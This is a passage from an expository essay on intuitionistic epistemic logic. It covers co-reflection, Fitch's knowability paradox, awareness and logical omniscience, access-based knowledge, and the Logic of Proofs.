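The counterexample implies q → r. It also implies Kq → r, because Kq gives Kp by distribution, Kp gives p, and p gives r. By the same reasoning it implies KKq → r, KKKq → r and so on. Li proved that each of these formulas is strictly stronger than the one before, and that every consequence of the counterexample that doesn't contain p follows from one of them. So no single consequence without p implies them all.

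### Provability and verification in classical logic

In 1933 Kurt Gödel explained intuitionistic logic in classical terms by translating it into S4, a classical modal logic in which □φ means that φ is provable. The translation puts □ in front of every subformula, so an intuitionistic p becomes □p. In S4, p on its own means only that p is true. A formula is a theorem of intuitionistic logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of S4.

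Artemov and Protopopescu extend S4 with an operator V for "it is verified that". V obeys distribution, and two further axioms govern it: □φ → Vφ, which says that whatever is provable is verified, and ¬□V⊥, which says that nobody can prove that a contradiction is verified. Kφ becomes □V□φ, "it is provable that someone has verified that φ is provable". The main part of the translation of co-reflection, for an atom p, is

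□p → □V□p

In S4, □p implies □□□p, because whatever is provable is provably provable. The first axiom for V gives □□p → V□p, and since this is a theorem, □□□p implies □V□p. So □p → □V□p, the translation of co-reflection, is provable. The system does not prove p → Vp, which would say that every truth is verified. It also does not prove □V□p → □p, the translation of reflection. The translation thus shows a classical reader that co-reflection is about provable statements, not all true ones.

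In *An Arithmetical Interpretation of Verification and Intuitionistic Knowledge*, Protopopescu (2016) interprets V within Peano arithmetic. □ stands for proof from the axioms, and V can have several meanings. For instance, Vφ can mean that φ follows from the axioms together with the statement that they are consistent. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that statement, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so Vφ can be true even when φ has no proof from the axioms alone.

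Vφ can also mean that φ follows from the axioms together with the statement that they are inconsistent. This V verifies the false statement that the axioms are inconsistent, yet it meets all the conditions, because nobody can prove from the axioms that it verifies a contradiction. Provable consistency therefore does not guarantee that a kind of verification is reliable.

### Logics that keep reflection

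Other intuitionists have kept Kφ → φ and given up co-reflection. One cannot keep both in general, since φ and Kφ would then be equivalent.

Timothy Williamson's *On intuitionistic modal epistemic logic* (1992) also reads K as "it is verified that", and Williamson agrees that a verification need not be a strict proof. But he takes a statement to be true if and only if it is possible to verify it, which we can write as φ ↔ ◇Kφ, with ◇ for "it is possible that". Reflection follows, because whatever someone has verified is possible to verify, and is therefore true. Co-reflection does not follow, since it may be possible to verify something that nobody has verified. However, co-reflection returns if we add the plausible principle ◇◇φ → ◇φ. Then ◇φ implies ◇◇Kφ, which implies ◇Kφ and hence φ. Possibility then amounts to truth, so ◇Kφ is equivalent to Kφ, and φ is therefore equivalent to Kφ.

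In *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic, Kripke Models and Fitch's Paradox*, Proietti starts from Kripke's models, which he takes to represent the growing information of an ideal agent. He too assumes reflection but not co-reflection. Artemov and Protopopescu object that neither Proietti nor Williamson bases knowledge on the proof interpretation, and that proofs do not appear in Kripke's models.

This is a fair historical point, but it does not show that reflection is wrong. The three accounts differ over what makes a statement true. If only a proof can make it true, then the owner of the stolen wallet knows something that is not yet true. Crispin Wright, for one, holds that an operator without reflection could not represent knowledge. If the possibility of verification is enough, the cut backpack already makes the statement true and reflection is harmless.

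### Several agents

IEL has a single knowledge operator, K, and recent work adds more agents. In *Intuitionistic modal logics*, Balbiani (2025) studies distributed knowledge, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. If one person knows p and another knows p → q, they have distributed knowledge of q. Balbiani gives complete axioms for logics of distributed knowledge based on IEL and IEL⁻, and for rival logics with reflection in place of co-reflection.

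These logics also have an operator for what is compatible with a group's knowledge. Intuitionists cannot define it as ¬K¬, as classical logicians do, and a clause that works is hard to find. Sato reports that under Leonardo Pacheco's clause, "φ is possible for the agent" is true at exactly the same states as ¬¬φ in every model of IEL, so the operator adds nothing new. Balbiani's clause avoids this equivalence by referring to earlier states, so that a statement stays possible if it was ever possible. But a statement can then count as compatible with the agent's knowledge even after the agent has come to know its negation.

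Co-reflection is harder to defend when there are several agents. Balbiani's versions of IEL and IEL⁻ contain φ → Kφ for every group, including groups of one, so in these logics everybody knows Fermat's Last Theorem once Andrew Wiles has proved it. Zenger starts from the observation that most mathematicians are unaware of most proven theorems. Zenger studies a logic of common knowledge, introduced by Gerhard Jäger and Michel Marti, in which a state contains what anyone has proved and each agent may know only part of it.

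Suppose again that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis at state 1 and somebody has at state 2. By state 3, a mathematician has read the proof. At state 2 the hypothesis is true, but she does not know it because she still considers state 1 possible. At state 3 she considers only state 3 possible, so she knows it.

Zenger requires that an agent already considers possible everything it considers possible at any later state, so that knowledge persists. If agents also never make mistakes, they always consider the actual state possible, and reflection holds. Together, these conditions imply that an agent considers every later state possible. This is the reverse of Artemov and Protopopescu's first condition, which allows only later states into the audit set. If a model met all these conditions, the agent would consider exactly the later states possible, and Kφ would be equivalent to φ.

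Under the S5 conditions, if the mathematician considers state 3 possible at state 1, she must also consider state 1 possible at state 3. She can therefore never learn the Riemann hypothesis, even by reading the proof. Zenger calls such agents "hyper-skeptical" because they know only what was true from the beginning.

Zenger's account is more natural for a community of mathematicians. Artemov and Protopopescu's K makes better sense as "someone has verified that φ has a proof", with no particular person in mind. On that reading, it is unsurprising that a single proof is enough.

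## Must the agent actually hold the proof?

Artemov and Protopopescu's K requires only one proof, but that proof must exist, and intuitionists disagree about what it takes for a proof to exist. In 1644, neither Mersenne nor anyone else had a proof that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, though anyone could have found one with enough long division. If a proof existed anyway, the statement was already true but unknown. Otherwise, it was not yet true, so there was no such truth to know.

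### Constructed proofs and timeless proofs

Brouwer wrote that "there are no unexperienced truths", and Heyting wrote that in mathematics "to exist" must mean the same as "to be constructed". On their view, a proof comes into existence when someone carries out the construction. Taken strictly, this means Fermat's Last Theorem was not true until Wiles proved it.

The Swedish logicians Dag Prawitz and Per Martin-Löf think of proofs as timeless. Dean and Kurokawa (2009) collect their statements on this in *From the Knowability Paradox to the existence of proofs*. Prawitz finds it "strange and unfortunate" to use "true" for "known to be true", because there are many truths that nobody knows today. For him, a statement is true if a proof of it potentially exists, but asserting it correctly requires a proof that actually exists. Martin-Löf likewise takes "A is true", "there exists a proof of A"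 and "A can be proved" to mean the same thing. Neither believes in proofs beyond human reach, and Prawitz insists that a proof is something we can in principle come to know.

The philosopher Michael Dummett's position is less clear. He said in several works that a mathematical statement is true if and only if a proof of it exists, which resembles Martin-Löf's view. But he objected to proofs that exist independently of our knowledge, because anyone who accepts them has no reason to reject numbers that exist independently of us. He also feared that a proof of any given statement would then definitely either exist or not, which would make every statement true or false. At times he considered the view that mathematical statements become true. Yet in 1998 he allowed that it may be true that a large number is prime before anyone has tested it, provided that we have a method that would show it.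 He therefore accepted some truths without actual proofs, but only where we already know how to get the proof.

Whether φ → Kφ holds also depends on what K requires. Suppose Kφ requires someone to be actually aware of a proof. If proofs exist only once someone has constructed them, φ → Kφ holds, since whoever constructed the proof was aware of it. If proofs are timeless, one may exist without anyone being aware of it, and only φ → ◇Kφ follows, meaning that if φ is true, it is possible to know φ. Artemov and Protopopescu require actual awareness and take proofs to be constructed. They point out that one could also keep φ → Kφ with timeless proofs by reading Kφ as "φ can be known under appropriate conditions". But then Kφ already held in 1644 for the statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, which is hardly knowledge in the usual sense.

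### From "can be known" to "is known"

An argument by the American logicians Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch seems to show that the principle φ → ◇Kφ is as strong as φ → Kφ, although it looks much more modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the argument to a referee's report that Church wrote anonymously in 1945. Fitch published it in 1963 in a paper that analysed value roughly as what people would desire if they knew certain truths. Unknowable truths were a problem for that analysis. In 1976 W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered the argument and used it against the view that every truth can be verified.

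In this argument Kφ means that someone knows φ at some time, and □ means "it is necessary that". Let p be any statement.

1. Suppose someone knows that p is true and that nobody ever knows it: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves, so Kp and K¬Kp.
3. Knowledge implies truth, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp, which contradicts Kp.
4. The supposition is therefore false, and since the refutation used no other assumptions, it is necessarily false: □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
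5. Nothing necessarily false is possible: ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
6. If every truth can be known, this must apply to p ∧ ¬Kp too: (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
7. From lines 5 and 6, ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp).
8. If p is true, then ¬Kp would contradict line 7. So p → ¬¬Kp.
9. Removing the double negation gives p → Kp.

Since p was arbitrary, every truth is known. Williamson illustrates why this is absurd with the number of tennis balls in his garden on 4 July 1990. If nobody ever counts them, then, at least for a classical logician, either "the number was even" or "the number was odd" is an unknown truth.

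An intuitionist rejects the step from line 8 to line 9. Artemov and Protopopescu deny that Kφ → φ holds in general, but even they accept line 3, because they can prove Kφ → φ when φ is a negation, as ¬Kp is. Maffezioli, Naibo and Negri (2013), in *The Church–Fitch knowability paradox in the light of structural proof theory*, built a proof system for reasoning with the knowability principle and showed that line 9 is derivable in its classical version but not by any route in its intuitionistic one.

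In 1982 Williamson proposed that opponents of unknowable truths should adopt intuitionistic logic and stop at line 8. They can then hold both that no truth is unknown, ¬∃p(p ∧ ¬Kp), and that not all truths are known, ¬∀p(p → Kp), where p ranges over statements. These claims contradict each other in classical logic, but an intuitionist can refute "all truths are known" without being able to produce an exception. Jonathan Kvanvig asks why we should prefer this roundabout way of admitting ignorance to the ordinary one. "Not all truths are known" does seem to omit the particular question someone has in mind when they point out that nobody counted the tennis balls.

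Artemov and Protopopescu instead accept line 9, which they justify directly from the proof interpretation, without relying on Church and Fitch. They therefore cannot use Williamson's second formula. They also object to φ → ◇Kφ as a classical statement of what intuitionists believe. Read classically, it means that every truth can be known, whether or not it has a proof, which intuitionists never claimed.

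### Reading a proof, and when

In 1979 Hart noticed that an intuitionist might have a good argument for φ → Kφ. Suppose you are given a sentence and a proof of it. "Read the proof; thereby you come to know that the sentence is true." If you then reflect, you recognize that somebody now knows the sentence. You have turned a proof of φ into a proof of Kφ, which is what an intuitionistic proof of the conditional must do. Hart took this to reflect poorly on intuitionism, since we have good inductive grounds for believing that there are truths nobody yet knows.

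Artemov and Protopopescu reply that Hart defends the conditional on its intuitionistic reading and then rejects it on its classical reading. This is a fair reply to Hart's conclusion, but his argument starts with a proof that somebody can hand over, which fits Brouwer's view of proof better than Prawitz's. If proofs exist timelessly, as Prawitz holds, φ may have a proof that nobody has found and so nobody can read. While nobody knows φ, there can be no proof that someone actually does. On Prawitz's view, then, Hart's argument supports only φ → ◇Kφ.

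In 1988, Williamson tried to block Hart's argument by distinguishing proof tokens from proof types. A token is a proof carried out at a particular time, and two tokens belong to the same type if they have the same structure and conclusion. He required that if two tokens share a type, the method that proves a conditional turns them into tokens that also share a type. He also read Kφ as "there is a time at which φ is proved".

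Suppose that a mathematician goes through a proof of φ on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday. These are two tokens of one type. Hart's method turns Monday's token into a proof that φ was proved on Monday, and Tuesday's into a proof that φ was proved on Tuesday. The two results have different conclusions, so they are of different types, and the method fails Williamson's requirement. If we already have a proof of φ, we can avoid this problem by using a method that always returns the proof about Monday. If nobody has proved φ, there is no such date to use, so φ → Kφ is not valid in general.

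Artemov and Protopopescu answer that the proof interpretation does not mention time. A proof's correctness does not depend on when someone carried it out. This defends their own K, which requires only evidence that a verification exists, but it does not show that Williamson had no reason to add dates. If Kφ means that there is a time at which someone proves φ, a constructive proof of Kφ has to supply the time, just as a constructive proof that somebody stole your wallet has to identify the thief. The two sides are therefore discussing different operators, and φ → Kφ is much harder to defend for Williamson's, which is closer to actual knowledge.

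### Does ignorance turn into falsity?

Philip Percival argued in 1990 that stopping at line 8 does not help either. His objection uses only φ → ¬¬Kφ, so it applies to Williamson's proposal as well as to Artemov and Protopopescu's logic. It also applies to Dummett, who adopted φ → ¬¬Kφ in his last reply to the paradox as the right way to express that truths can be known. This principle makes ¬Kφ equivalent to ¬φ, as in Artemov and Protopopescu's logic. Suppose ¬Kφ. Then φ would give ¬¬Kφ, a contradiction, so ¬φ. Conversely, ¬φ implies ¬Kφ because nobody can know a falsehood.

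The equivalence also implies ¬(¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ), which Percival reads as the claim that no statement stays undecided forever. If both ¬Kφ and ¬K¬φ held, the equivalence would give ¬φ and ¬¬φ, which contradict each other.

Percival argued that ¬φ and ¬Kφ cannot be equivalent, because a false mathematical statement is necessarily false, whereas ignorance is contingent. Let φ be "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime". Then ¬φ is necessarily true, and if Percival is right, there should be some possible situation in which ¬φ is true but ¬Kφ is not. Artemov and Protopopescu point out that someone in that situation would know a necessary falsehood, which is impossible. Mersenne, for example, believed that the number was prime, but he could not have known it. So ¬Kφ is as necessary as ¬φ, which fully answers Percival's argument.

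The tennis balls are a better test. Let p again be the statement that their number was even, and suppose that nobody ever counts them. If ¬Kp meant only that nobody ever knows p, it would be true, and ¬p would follow by the equivalence. But nobody ever knows ¬p either, so the same reasoning would give ¬¬p, which contradicts ¬p. Artemov and Protopopescu avoid the contradiction because their ¬Kp means that a verification of p is impossible, and nobody has shown this for p or for ¬p. Percival's second result then means only that one can never rule out both verifying a statement and verifying its negation.

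The reply works, but it relies on a very strong sense of "impossible". If Williamson threw the balls away without keeping a record, nobody could in practice find out how many there were, but this would not show that a verification is contradictory, so ¬Kp would remain unproved. Williamson offers ¬∀p(Kp ∨ K¬p), "not every statement is decided", as a way for intuitionists to admit that some questions stay open. An intuitionist can consistently assert this, but like his earlier formula, it does not imply that the question about the tennis balls is open. David DeVidi and Graham Solomon accept Percival's consequences as a central part of any theory that explains truth in terms of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most others find intuitionistic logic by itself an unsatisfying answer to the paradox.

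Percival also doubted that the proof interpretation applies outside mathematics, since statements about tennis balls do not have proofs. Artemov and Protopopescu respond that the interpretation never mentions numbers or functions, and that courts, for example, use notions of proof and conclusive evidence. This is their weakest reply, because new evidence can overturn a verdict, whereas a constructive proof guarantees its conclusion. Dean and Kurokawa see the same gap between proof and ordinary empirical evidence, and set empirical knowledge aside when they defend the view that truth requires proof.

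### Proofs that nobody has constructed

Dean and Kurokawa argue that the Church–Fitch argument misrepresents the views it targets. Dummett, Prawitz and Martin-Löf usually explain truth as the existence of a proof, and seldom by combining "possible" with "known". Dean and Kurokawa therefore write x:φ for "x is a proof of φ" and E(x) for "someone has constructed x". They express the claim that every truth can be known as φ → ∃x(x:φ), and the claim that φ is known as ∃x(E(x) ∧ x:φ), which means that someone has constructed a proof of φ.

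They first argue that even a strict intuitionist needs proofs that nobody has constructed. Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of Peano arithmetic, proves for each number that it is prime or not prime. Whenever this system proves a disjunction of this kind, it also proves one of the two halves. So for each number there is a proof that it is prime or a proof that it is not. In June 2008 nobody knew whether 2⁴¹˒⁸⁵⁴˒⁵⁶⁷ − 1 was prime, so nobody had constructed whichever of the two proofs exists. There must be infinitely many unconstructed proofs like this, because people have constructed only finitely many.

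A follower of Brouwer could answer that we have a method for each number, and that the proof will exist once someone has carried out the method. The example does not refute this answer, because the example assumes that a proof already exists if we know how to construct it. But it raises a difficulty for Dummett, who in 1998 was willing to call such statements true and also explained truth as the existence of a proof.

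With the new notation, the Church–Fitch argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that p is true and that nobody has constructed a proof of p.
2. This conjunction is true, so it has a proof, y.
3. Dropping the second half of the conclusion turns y into a proof of p. Call this proof z.
4. If anyone had constructed z, the second half of the conjunction would be false. So nobody has constructed z.

Church and Fitch reached a contradiction at this point, but here it follows only that some proof exists that nobody has constructed, which Prawitz and Martin-Löf already believed. If constructing y always involved constructing z, nobody would have constructed y either, but that is not a contradiction. None of this requires rejecting classical logic. Zardini's *Truth, Demonstration and Knowledge* (2015) also offers a classical solution, in which truth requires the existence of a certain kind of "demonstration".

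Dean and Kurokawa prove that no contradiction can arise by some other route when p is an atom. They use a model that contains all proofs, with the constructed ones as a subset, and includes one special unconstructed item that counts as a proof of every true sentence. Nothing in mathematics resembles such an item, and they do not present the model as a description of real proofs.

They also use their system to answer Dummett's fear that timeless proofs would make every statement true or false. In an intuitionistic version of the system, the principle that every truth has a proof does not imply that, for every φ, a proof of φ either exists or does not. Dummett's worry remains for anyone who pictures the timeless proofs as a fixed collection, because that picture is itself a reason to think that each proof is either in the collection or not.

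It may still seem odd that y exists if nobody could have constructed it. Dean and Kurokawa reply that E(x) refers to a particular date, so someone may construct y later. For example, we can now prove the conjunction "four colours are enough for every map, and nobody knew this before 1976", although nobody could have proved it before 1976.

But the original argument was about what anyone knows at any time. If E(x) covers every proof that anyone will ever construct, then y proves that p is true and that nobody ever proves it, so nobody can construct y even at a later date. Michael Hand accepts this. He holds that there is a procedure for verifying such a conjunction, but that carrying it out would make the conjunction false. Prawitz similarly allowed that each conjunct may have a potential verification although the conjunction can never have an actual one. This is consistent, but it fits badly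 with Prawitz's claim that proofs are things we can in principle know, because nobody could ever know y.

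## Is lacking a proof the same failure as lacking awareness?

Fagin and Halpern would say that Mersenne did not explicitly know that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite because he was unaware of that statement. It seems just as natural to say that he lacked a proof. But intuitionistic epistemic logic (IEL) cannot represent his ignorance, because in IEL, as in Hintikka's logic, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

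### Omniscience in IEL

Artemov and Protopopescu show that IEL is a normal modal logic, so K obeys the two principles that made Hintikka's agents omniscient. These are distribution and necessitation, the rule that Kφ is a theorem whenever φ is. Necessitation follows from co-reflection, because φ and φ → Kφ together give Kφ.

The agent therefore knows every theorem of IEL and every consequence of what it knows. The models give the same result, because Kφ is true at a state when φ is true throughout that state's audit set. This is Hintikka's clause with the audit set in place of the accessible worlds. Artemov and Protopopescu also prove the converse of necessitation, that φ is a theorem whenever Kφ is. So the formulas the agent is certain to know are exactly the theorems of IEL.

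These theorems do not include all the classical ones. Let p be true at state 2 but not at the earlier state 1, and let the audit set of state 1 contain both states. At state 1 the agent knows ¬¬p but knows neither p nor the classical theorem p ∨ ¬p. Artemov and Protopopescu reject Kosta Došen's modal operator, which is equivalent to ¬¬, as a representation of intuitionistic knowledge because an agent would then know every classical theorem.

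Rejecting co-reflection does not by itself remove omniscience. Proietti rejects it, but his K is still the necessity operator of a normal modal logic.

In an August 2026 survey, Sato points out that necessitation and distribution together lead to logical omniscience. Sato also reports Artemov and Protopopescu's claim that IEL largely avoids the usual criticisms of classical epistemic logic. Their defence rests on reading co-reflection in terms of proofs. One can defend distribution similarly. If someone has verified that φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, applying the first proof to the second would give a proof of ψ.

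This is a good answer to the objection that IEL makes every truth known, but it does not help with theorems that nobody has derived. Co-reflection starts from a proof, and Artemov and Protopopescu note that checking a proof is generally feasible. Finding one can be much harder. According to Sato, deciding whether a formula is a theorem of IEL is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the logic of general awareness. Under necessitation, the agent knows the theorem whether or not anyone has found a proof.

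In IEL's models, an atom may not be true until someone proves it, but every theorem of the logic is true at every state, even one where nobody has established a single atom. Artemov and Protopopescu describe these states as the information of "an ideal researcher". The models therefore don't support the reply a follower of Brouwer might make, that a theorem is not true until someone proves it and so there is nothing yet for the agent to know.

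### An undecided statement

Let p be the Riemann hypothesis, and consider p ∨ ¬p in 1900, when nobody had proved or refuted p.

For Fagin and Halpern, the hypothesis p is either true or false at each world, so p ∨ ¬p is true at every world and everyone implicitly knows it. A mathematician who is aware of the formula also knows it explicitly, though she does not know which disjunct is true. Someone who has never heard of the hypothesis is unaware of p ∨ ¬p, so he does not know it explicitly. Telling him what the hypothesis says would be enough to give him that knowledge.

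In IEL, we can use state 1 of the model above to represent the situation in 1900. The formula p ∨ ¬p is not true there, and the agent does not know it. Explaining the hypothesis to more people would make no difference, but a proof of p would make p ∨ ¬p both true and known.

Lacking a proof and lacking awareness are different kinds of ignorance. Fagin and Halpern introduced awareness so that φ could be true while Xφ was not. In IEL, co-reflection makes Kφ true at every state where φ is true, so an agent can fail to know only what nobody has yet proved.

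IEL also cannot represent the man who has never heard of the hypothesis. Since p → p and ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p) are theorems, every agent knows them, whatever p says. *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* required an agent to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it, and IEL has no such requirement. An intuitionist can fairly object, though, that Fagin and Halpern's mathematician knows too much, because she knows that the hypothesis is either true or false without having a method for finding out which.

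### A theorem with a very long proof

Suppose an agent knows p₀ and a billion conditionals, listed in random order, which form a single chain of different atoms from p₀ to q. These imply q, and any proof of q has to use every conditional, because q would not follow if one were missing. Someone who used one conditional per second without a break would need almost 32 years.

In the logic of general awareness, we can leave q out of the awareness set, so the agent explicitly knows all the premises but not q. But if atoms generate awareness, we cannot leave q out, because it occurs in one of the conditionals, so the agent explicitly knows q at once. Kubono and Tojo's stricter definition of explicit knowledge gives the same result for an agent who is aware of every atom. To explain why the agent does not know q, we need a computational reading of awareness.

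In IEL, an agent that knows the premises also knows q, by a billion uses of distribution. If π is the conjunction of all the premises, then π → q is a theorem, which the agent knows even if it knows none of the premises. IEL has no awareness set from which to remove q, and if the premises are true at every state in an audit set, so is q.

Similarly, if Mersenne's number is composite at every state where the rules of multiplication are true, then in IEL he knows that it is composite, even though nobody had done the calculation. So IEL can represent a missing proof only when the statement does not follow from what the agent already knows.

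### Saying that someone does not know

The formula ¬X(p ∨ ¬p) is satisfiable, as the one-world model with the awareness set {p} showed.

The corresponding formula in IEL, ¬K(p ∨ ¬p), leads to a contradiction:

1. Suppose ¬K(p ∨ ¬p).
2. By co-reflection, p ∨ ¬p would imply K(p ∨ ¬p). So ¬(p ∨ ¬p).
3. But ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p) is a theorem, which contradicts line 2.

This argument does not use intuitionistic reflection, so it also works in the logic of belief, IEL⁻. By Glivenko's theorem, it extends from p ∨ ¬p to every classical tautology. So an agent's ignorance of a tautology, like its ignorance of anything else, appears only as a state where Kφ is not true.

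Agents in IEL cannot recognize their own ignorance either. Let q now be "there is a dog in the yard". Zoe knows that she does not know whether q is true, which would be written in IEL as K¬Kq ∧ K¬K¬q. Since K¬φ implies ¬φ, this gives ¬Kq and ¬K¬q, which cannot both be true in IEL, as Percival's argument about undecided statements showed.

| | Fagin and Halpern's X | Artemov and Protopopescu's K |
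|---|---|---|
| What makes φ true | how things are at a world | a proof of φ |
| What knowledge adds to truth | φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of φ | nothing, since a proof already gives knowledge |
| Which inferences knowledge is closed under | none in general; all inferences within the agent's vocabulary if atoms generate awareness | all intuitionistically valid ones |
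| How one expresses ignorance of φ | with the formula ¬Xφ | only by describing a state where Kφ is not true |
| What the agent must possess | information that rules out ¬φ, and φ in its awareness set | conclusive evidence that φ has a proof, though not necessarily the proof |

Intuitionistic negation makes ignorance hard to express, but we can avoid this difficulty while still basing knowledge on proof. In Artemov and Protopopescu's classical translation, Kp becomes □V□p. Putting a classical ¬ in front gives ¬□V□p, which is satisfiable and means that nobody can prove that someone has verified that p is provable.

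### Separating a proof from access to it

*Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (Lewitzka, 2020) also uses a classical logic to reason about proofs, but it requires more for knowledge than the existence of a proof. An agent knows φ if it has found access to a proof of φ. This can mean understanding the proof or becoming aware of it, and may take effort.

Lewitzka assumes a universe of possible proofs. An idealised mathematician, whom Lewitzka follows Brouwer in calling the "creative subject", carries out some of them, and these are the actual proofs. The formula □φ means that φ has an actual proof. For each agent i, there is then the following clause:

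A proof of Kᵢφ is a pair (s, t), where t is a proof of φ and s is an access to t that agent i has found.

Three principles show how this differs from IEL:

- **Kᵢφ → φ is valid.** Given the pair, we can simply take out t.
- **φ → Kᵢφ is not valid.** There may be a possible proof of φ to which the agent has found no access.
- **Kᵢ(φ ∨ ψ) → (Kᵢφ ∨ Kᵢψ) is valid.** A proof of a disjunction is a proof of one of its halves, so an agent with access to it has access to a proof of that half.

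The logic contains p ∨ ¬p as an axiom, but □(p ∨ ¬p) is not a theorem. If p is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician in 1900 who has access to neither a proof nor a refutation of p does not know p ∨ ¬p, and the logic can express this as ¬Kᵢ(p ∨ ¬p) without contradiction. As in Fagin and Halpern's logic, she fails to know something that is classically true. But explaining the hypothesis to her would not help, because what she lacks is access to a proof.

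Lewitzka's logic handles the long theorem less well. It assumes that every agent has "trivial access" to every actual proof, without any effort, which gives □φ → □Kᵢφ. It also treats every intuitionistic theorem as having an actual proof, so every agent knows π → q. An agent with access to proofs of φ → ψ and φ can always combine them to gain access to a proof of ψ. Anyone who knows p₀ and the billion conditionals therefore knows q.

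Trivial access also means that everyone knows Fermat's Last Theorem once Wiles has carried out his proof. Access therefore makes a difference only for proofs that the creative subject has not carried out. This is disappointing, because in the most familiar examples of people lacking access to a proof, the proof has been published but they cannot follow it.

This problem would remain even without the assumption of trivial access. In Lewitzka's models, formulas that are provably equivalent in intuitionistic logic express the same proposition, and knowledge depends only on the proposition. All intuitionistic theorems therefore express the same proposition, so an agent who knows one knows them all. Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds led to the same problem for classical theorems.

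Lewitzka's earlier *Reasoning about proof and knowledge* (2017) replaced φ → Kφ with the weaker □φ → □Kφ. There, knowing φ means having a justification for φ, and what counts as a justification depends on the agent. But Lewitzka assumes that every agent accepts all actual proofs as justifications, and that anyone with justifications for φ → ψ and φ has one for ψ. Logical omniscience therefore remains whether knowledge is based on verification, justification or access.

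### Combining awareness with intuitionistic logic

*Information, Awareness and Substructural Logics* (Sedlár 2013) comes close to combining the two accounts. Its agents are aware of pieces of information instead of formulas. An agent believes φ if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible and the agent is aware of a piece of information that corroborates (supports) φ. For example, a video of the defendant entering the victim's home corroborates the statement that the defendant is guilty.

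The worlds are classical, but the pieces of information can follow a weaker logic. A piece of information corroborates a disjunction only if it corroborates one of its disjuncts. So p ∨ ¬p is true at every world, but a mathematician in 1900 believes it only if she is aware of something that supports p or something that supports ¬p. Here, lacking awareness amounts to lacking evidence, but that evidence can be much weaker than a proof and can mislead.

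Sedlár's agents believe whatever follows from any single belief by the logic of the pieces of information, but they may believe φ and φ → ψ without believing ψ. A jury may be aware of what each of two witnesses said without being aware of the two statements taken together. Likewise, an agent who learned the billion conditionals from different sources need not believe q.

The theorem π → q is different, because every agent believes it if we choose intuitionistic logic for the pieces of information. Sedlár leaves that choice open. Under intuitionistic logic, every piece corroborates every intuitionistic theorem, and Sedlár requires each agent to be aware of at least one piece.

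*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) has a classical logic of events, although its partial states make it look intuitionistic. Later states refine these partial states, and a state may settle neither p nor ¬p. But p ∨ ¬p is still true at such a state, because the model requires only that one can always refine the state further until it settles whether p is true. Awareness is a separate condition, as it is for Fagin and Halpern.

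One could also add awareness sets directly to IEL's models and define Xφ as Kφ ∧ Aφ. Someone who had never heard of the Riemann hypothesis would then not explicitly know p → p, and an agent could fail to know π → q. But formulas in these models never stop being true, so an agent's awareness could only grow. ¬Aφ would mean that the agent never becomes aware of φ, so there would still be no formula for someone who has not heard of the hypothesis today but may hear of it tomorrow.

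## Can a logic say which proof the agent has?

In IEL, Kφ means that someone has verified that φ has a proof, and in Lewitzka's logic Kᵢφ means that agent i has access to a proof of φ. Neither formula specifies which proof. Justification logic replaces them with formulas of the form t:φ, read "t justifies φ", where the justification term t stands for a particular proof or piece of evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) introduces the idea with an example. If you say that Abraham Lincoln was tall and somebody asks how you know, you would probably mention the books you had read and the photographs you had seen, rather than say that he was tall in every situation compatible with your knowledge. Hintikka's K requires φ to be true at every accessible world, whereas your answer gives a reason for believing φ.

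### From provability to proofs

Justification logic began as an attempt to finish what Gödel started in 1933, when he translated intuitionistic logic into S4 and read □ as "provable". He noticed that □φ cannot mean that φ is provable in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic:

1. □⊥ → ⊥ is an instance of the S4 axiom □φ → φ. On this reading, it means that the system does not prove a contradiction.
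2. If a formula is a theorem of S4, so is the same formula with □ in front. So □(□⊥ → ⊥) is a theorem.
3. That would mean that the system proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, Gödel suggested using "t is a proof of φ" instead. This avoids the problem because Peano arithmetic can prove, for any particular proof, that it does not prove a contradiction, even though it cannot prove the general statement that no proof does. The lecture was not published until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had rediscovered the idea and developed it into the Logic of Proofs (LP), the first justification logic. He published a fuller account in 2001.

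LP matches S4 exactly. Replacing every term in a theorem of LP with □ gives a theorem of S4. Conversely, Artemov's realization theorem provides an algorithm that replaces each □ in a theorem of S4 with a term, so that the result is a theorem of LP. For example, □(p ∧ q) → □p becomes

x:(p ∧ q) → (c·x):p

Here x is any proof of p ∧ q, c is a proof of the axiom (p ∧ q) → p, and c·x is the proof of p made by combining them. The proof interpretation requires a method that turns any proof of p ∧ q into a proof of p, and the term c·x describes one.

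The terms stand for ordinary proofs in Peano arithmetic. Protopopescu explains that each term denotes a number, and t:φ means that this number codes a proof of φ. Intuitionistic logic therefore translates into S4, S4 into LP, and LP into arithmetic, which gives the proof interpretation the exact form it lacked. Artemov's translation of LP into arithmetic allowed only finitely many axioms to have constants like c. In *Weak Arithmetical Interpretations for the Logic of Proofs*, Kuznets and Studer remove this restriction by weakening the interpretation. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that provability in Peano arithmetic, without terms, obeys a different modal logic, GL. In *On Two Models of Provability*, Artemov regards GL and LP as complementary.

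### Building a reason

Variables such as x and y stand for unspecified proofs, and constants stand for proofs of axioms, which LP does not analyse further. Three operations build longer terms:

- **Application:** s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). A proof of a conditional and a proof of its first half combine into a proof of its second half.
- **Sum:** s:φ → (s + t):φ, and t:φ → (s + t):φ. If one volume of an encyclopedia justifies φ, so do both volumes together.
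- **Proof checking:** t:φ → !t:(t:φ). The term !t stands for a proof that t proves φ, much like a referee's report on t.

LP also contains classical propositional logic, the principle t:φ → φ, and a rule for introducing constants for axioms.

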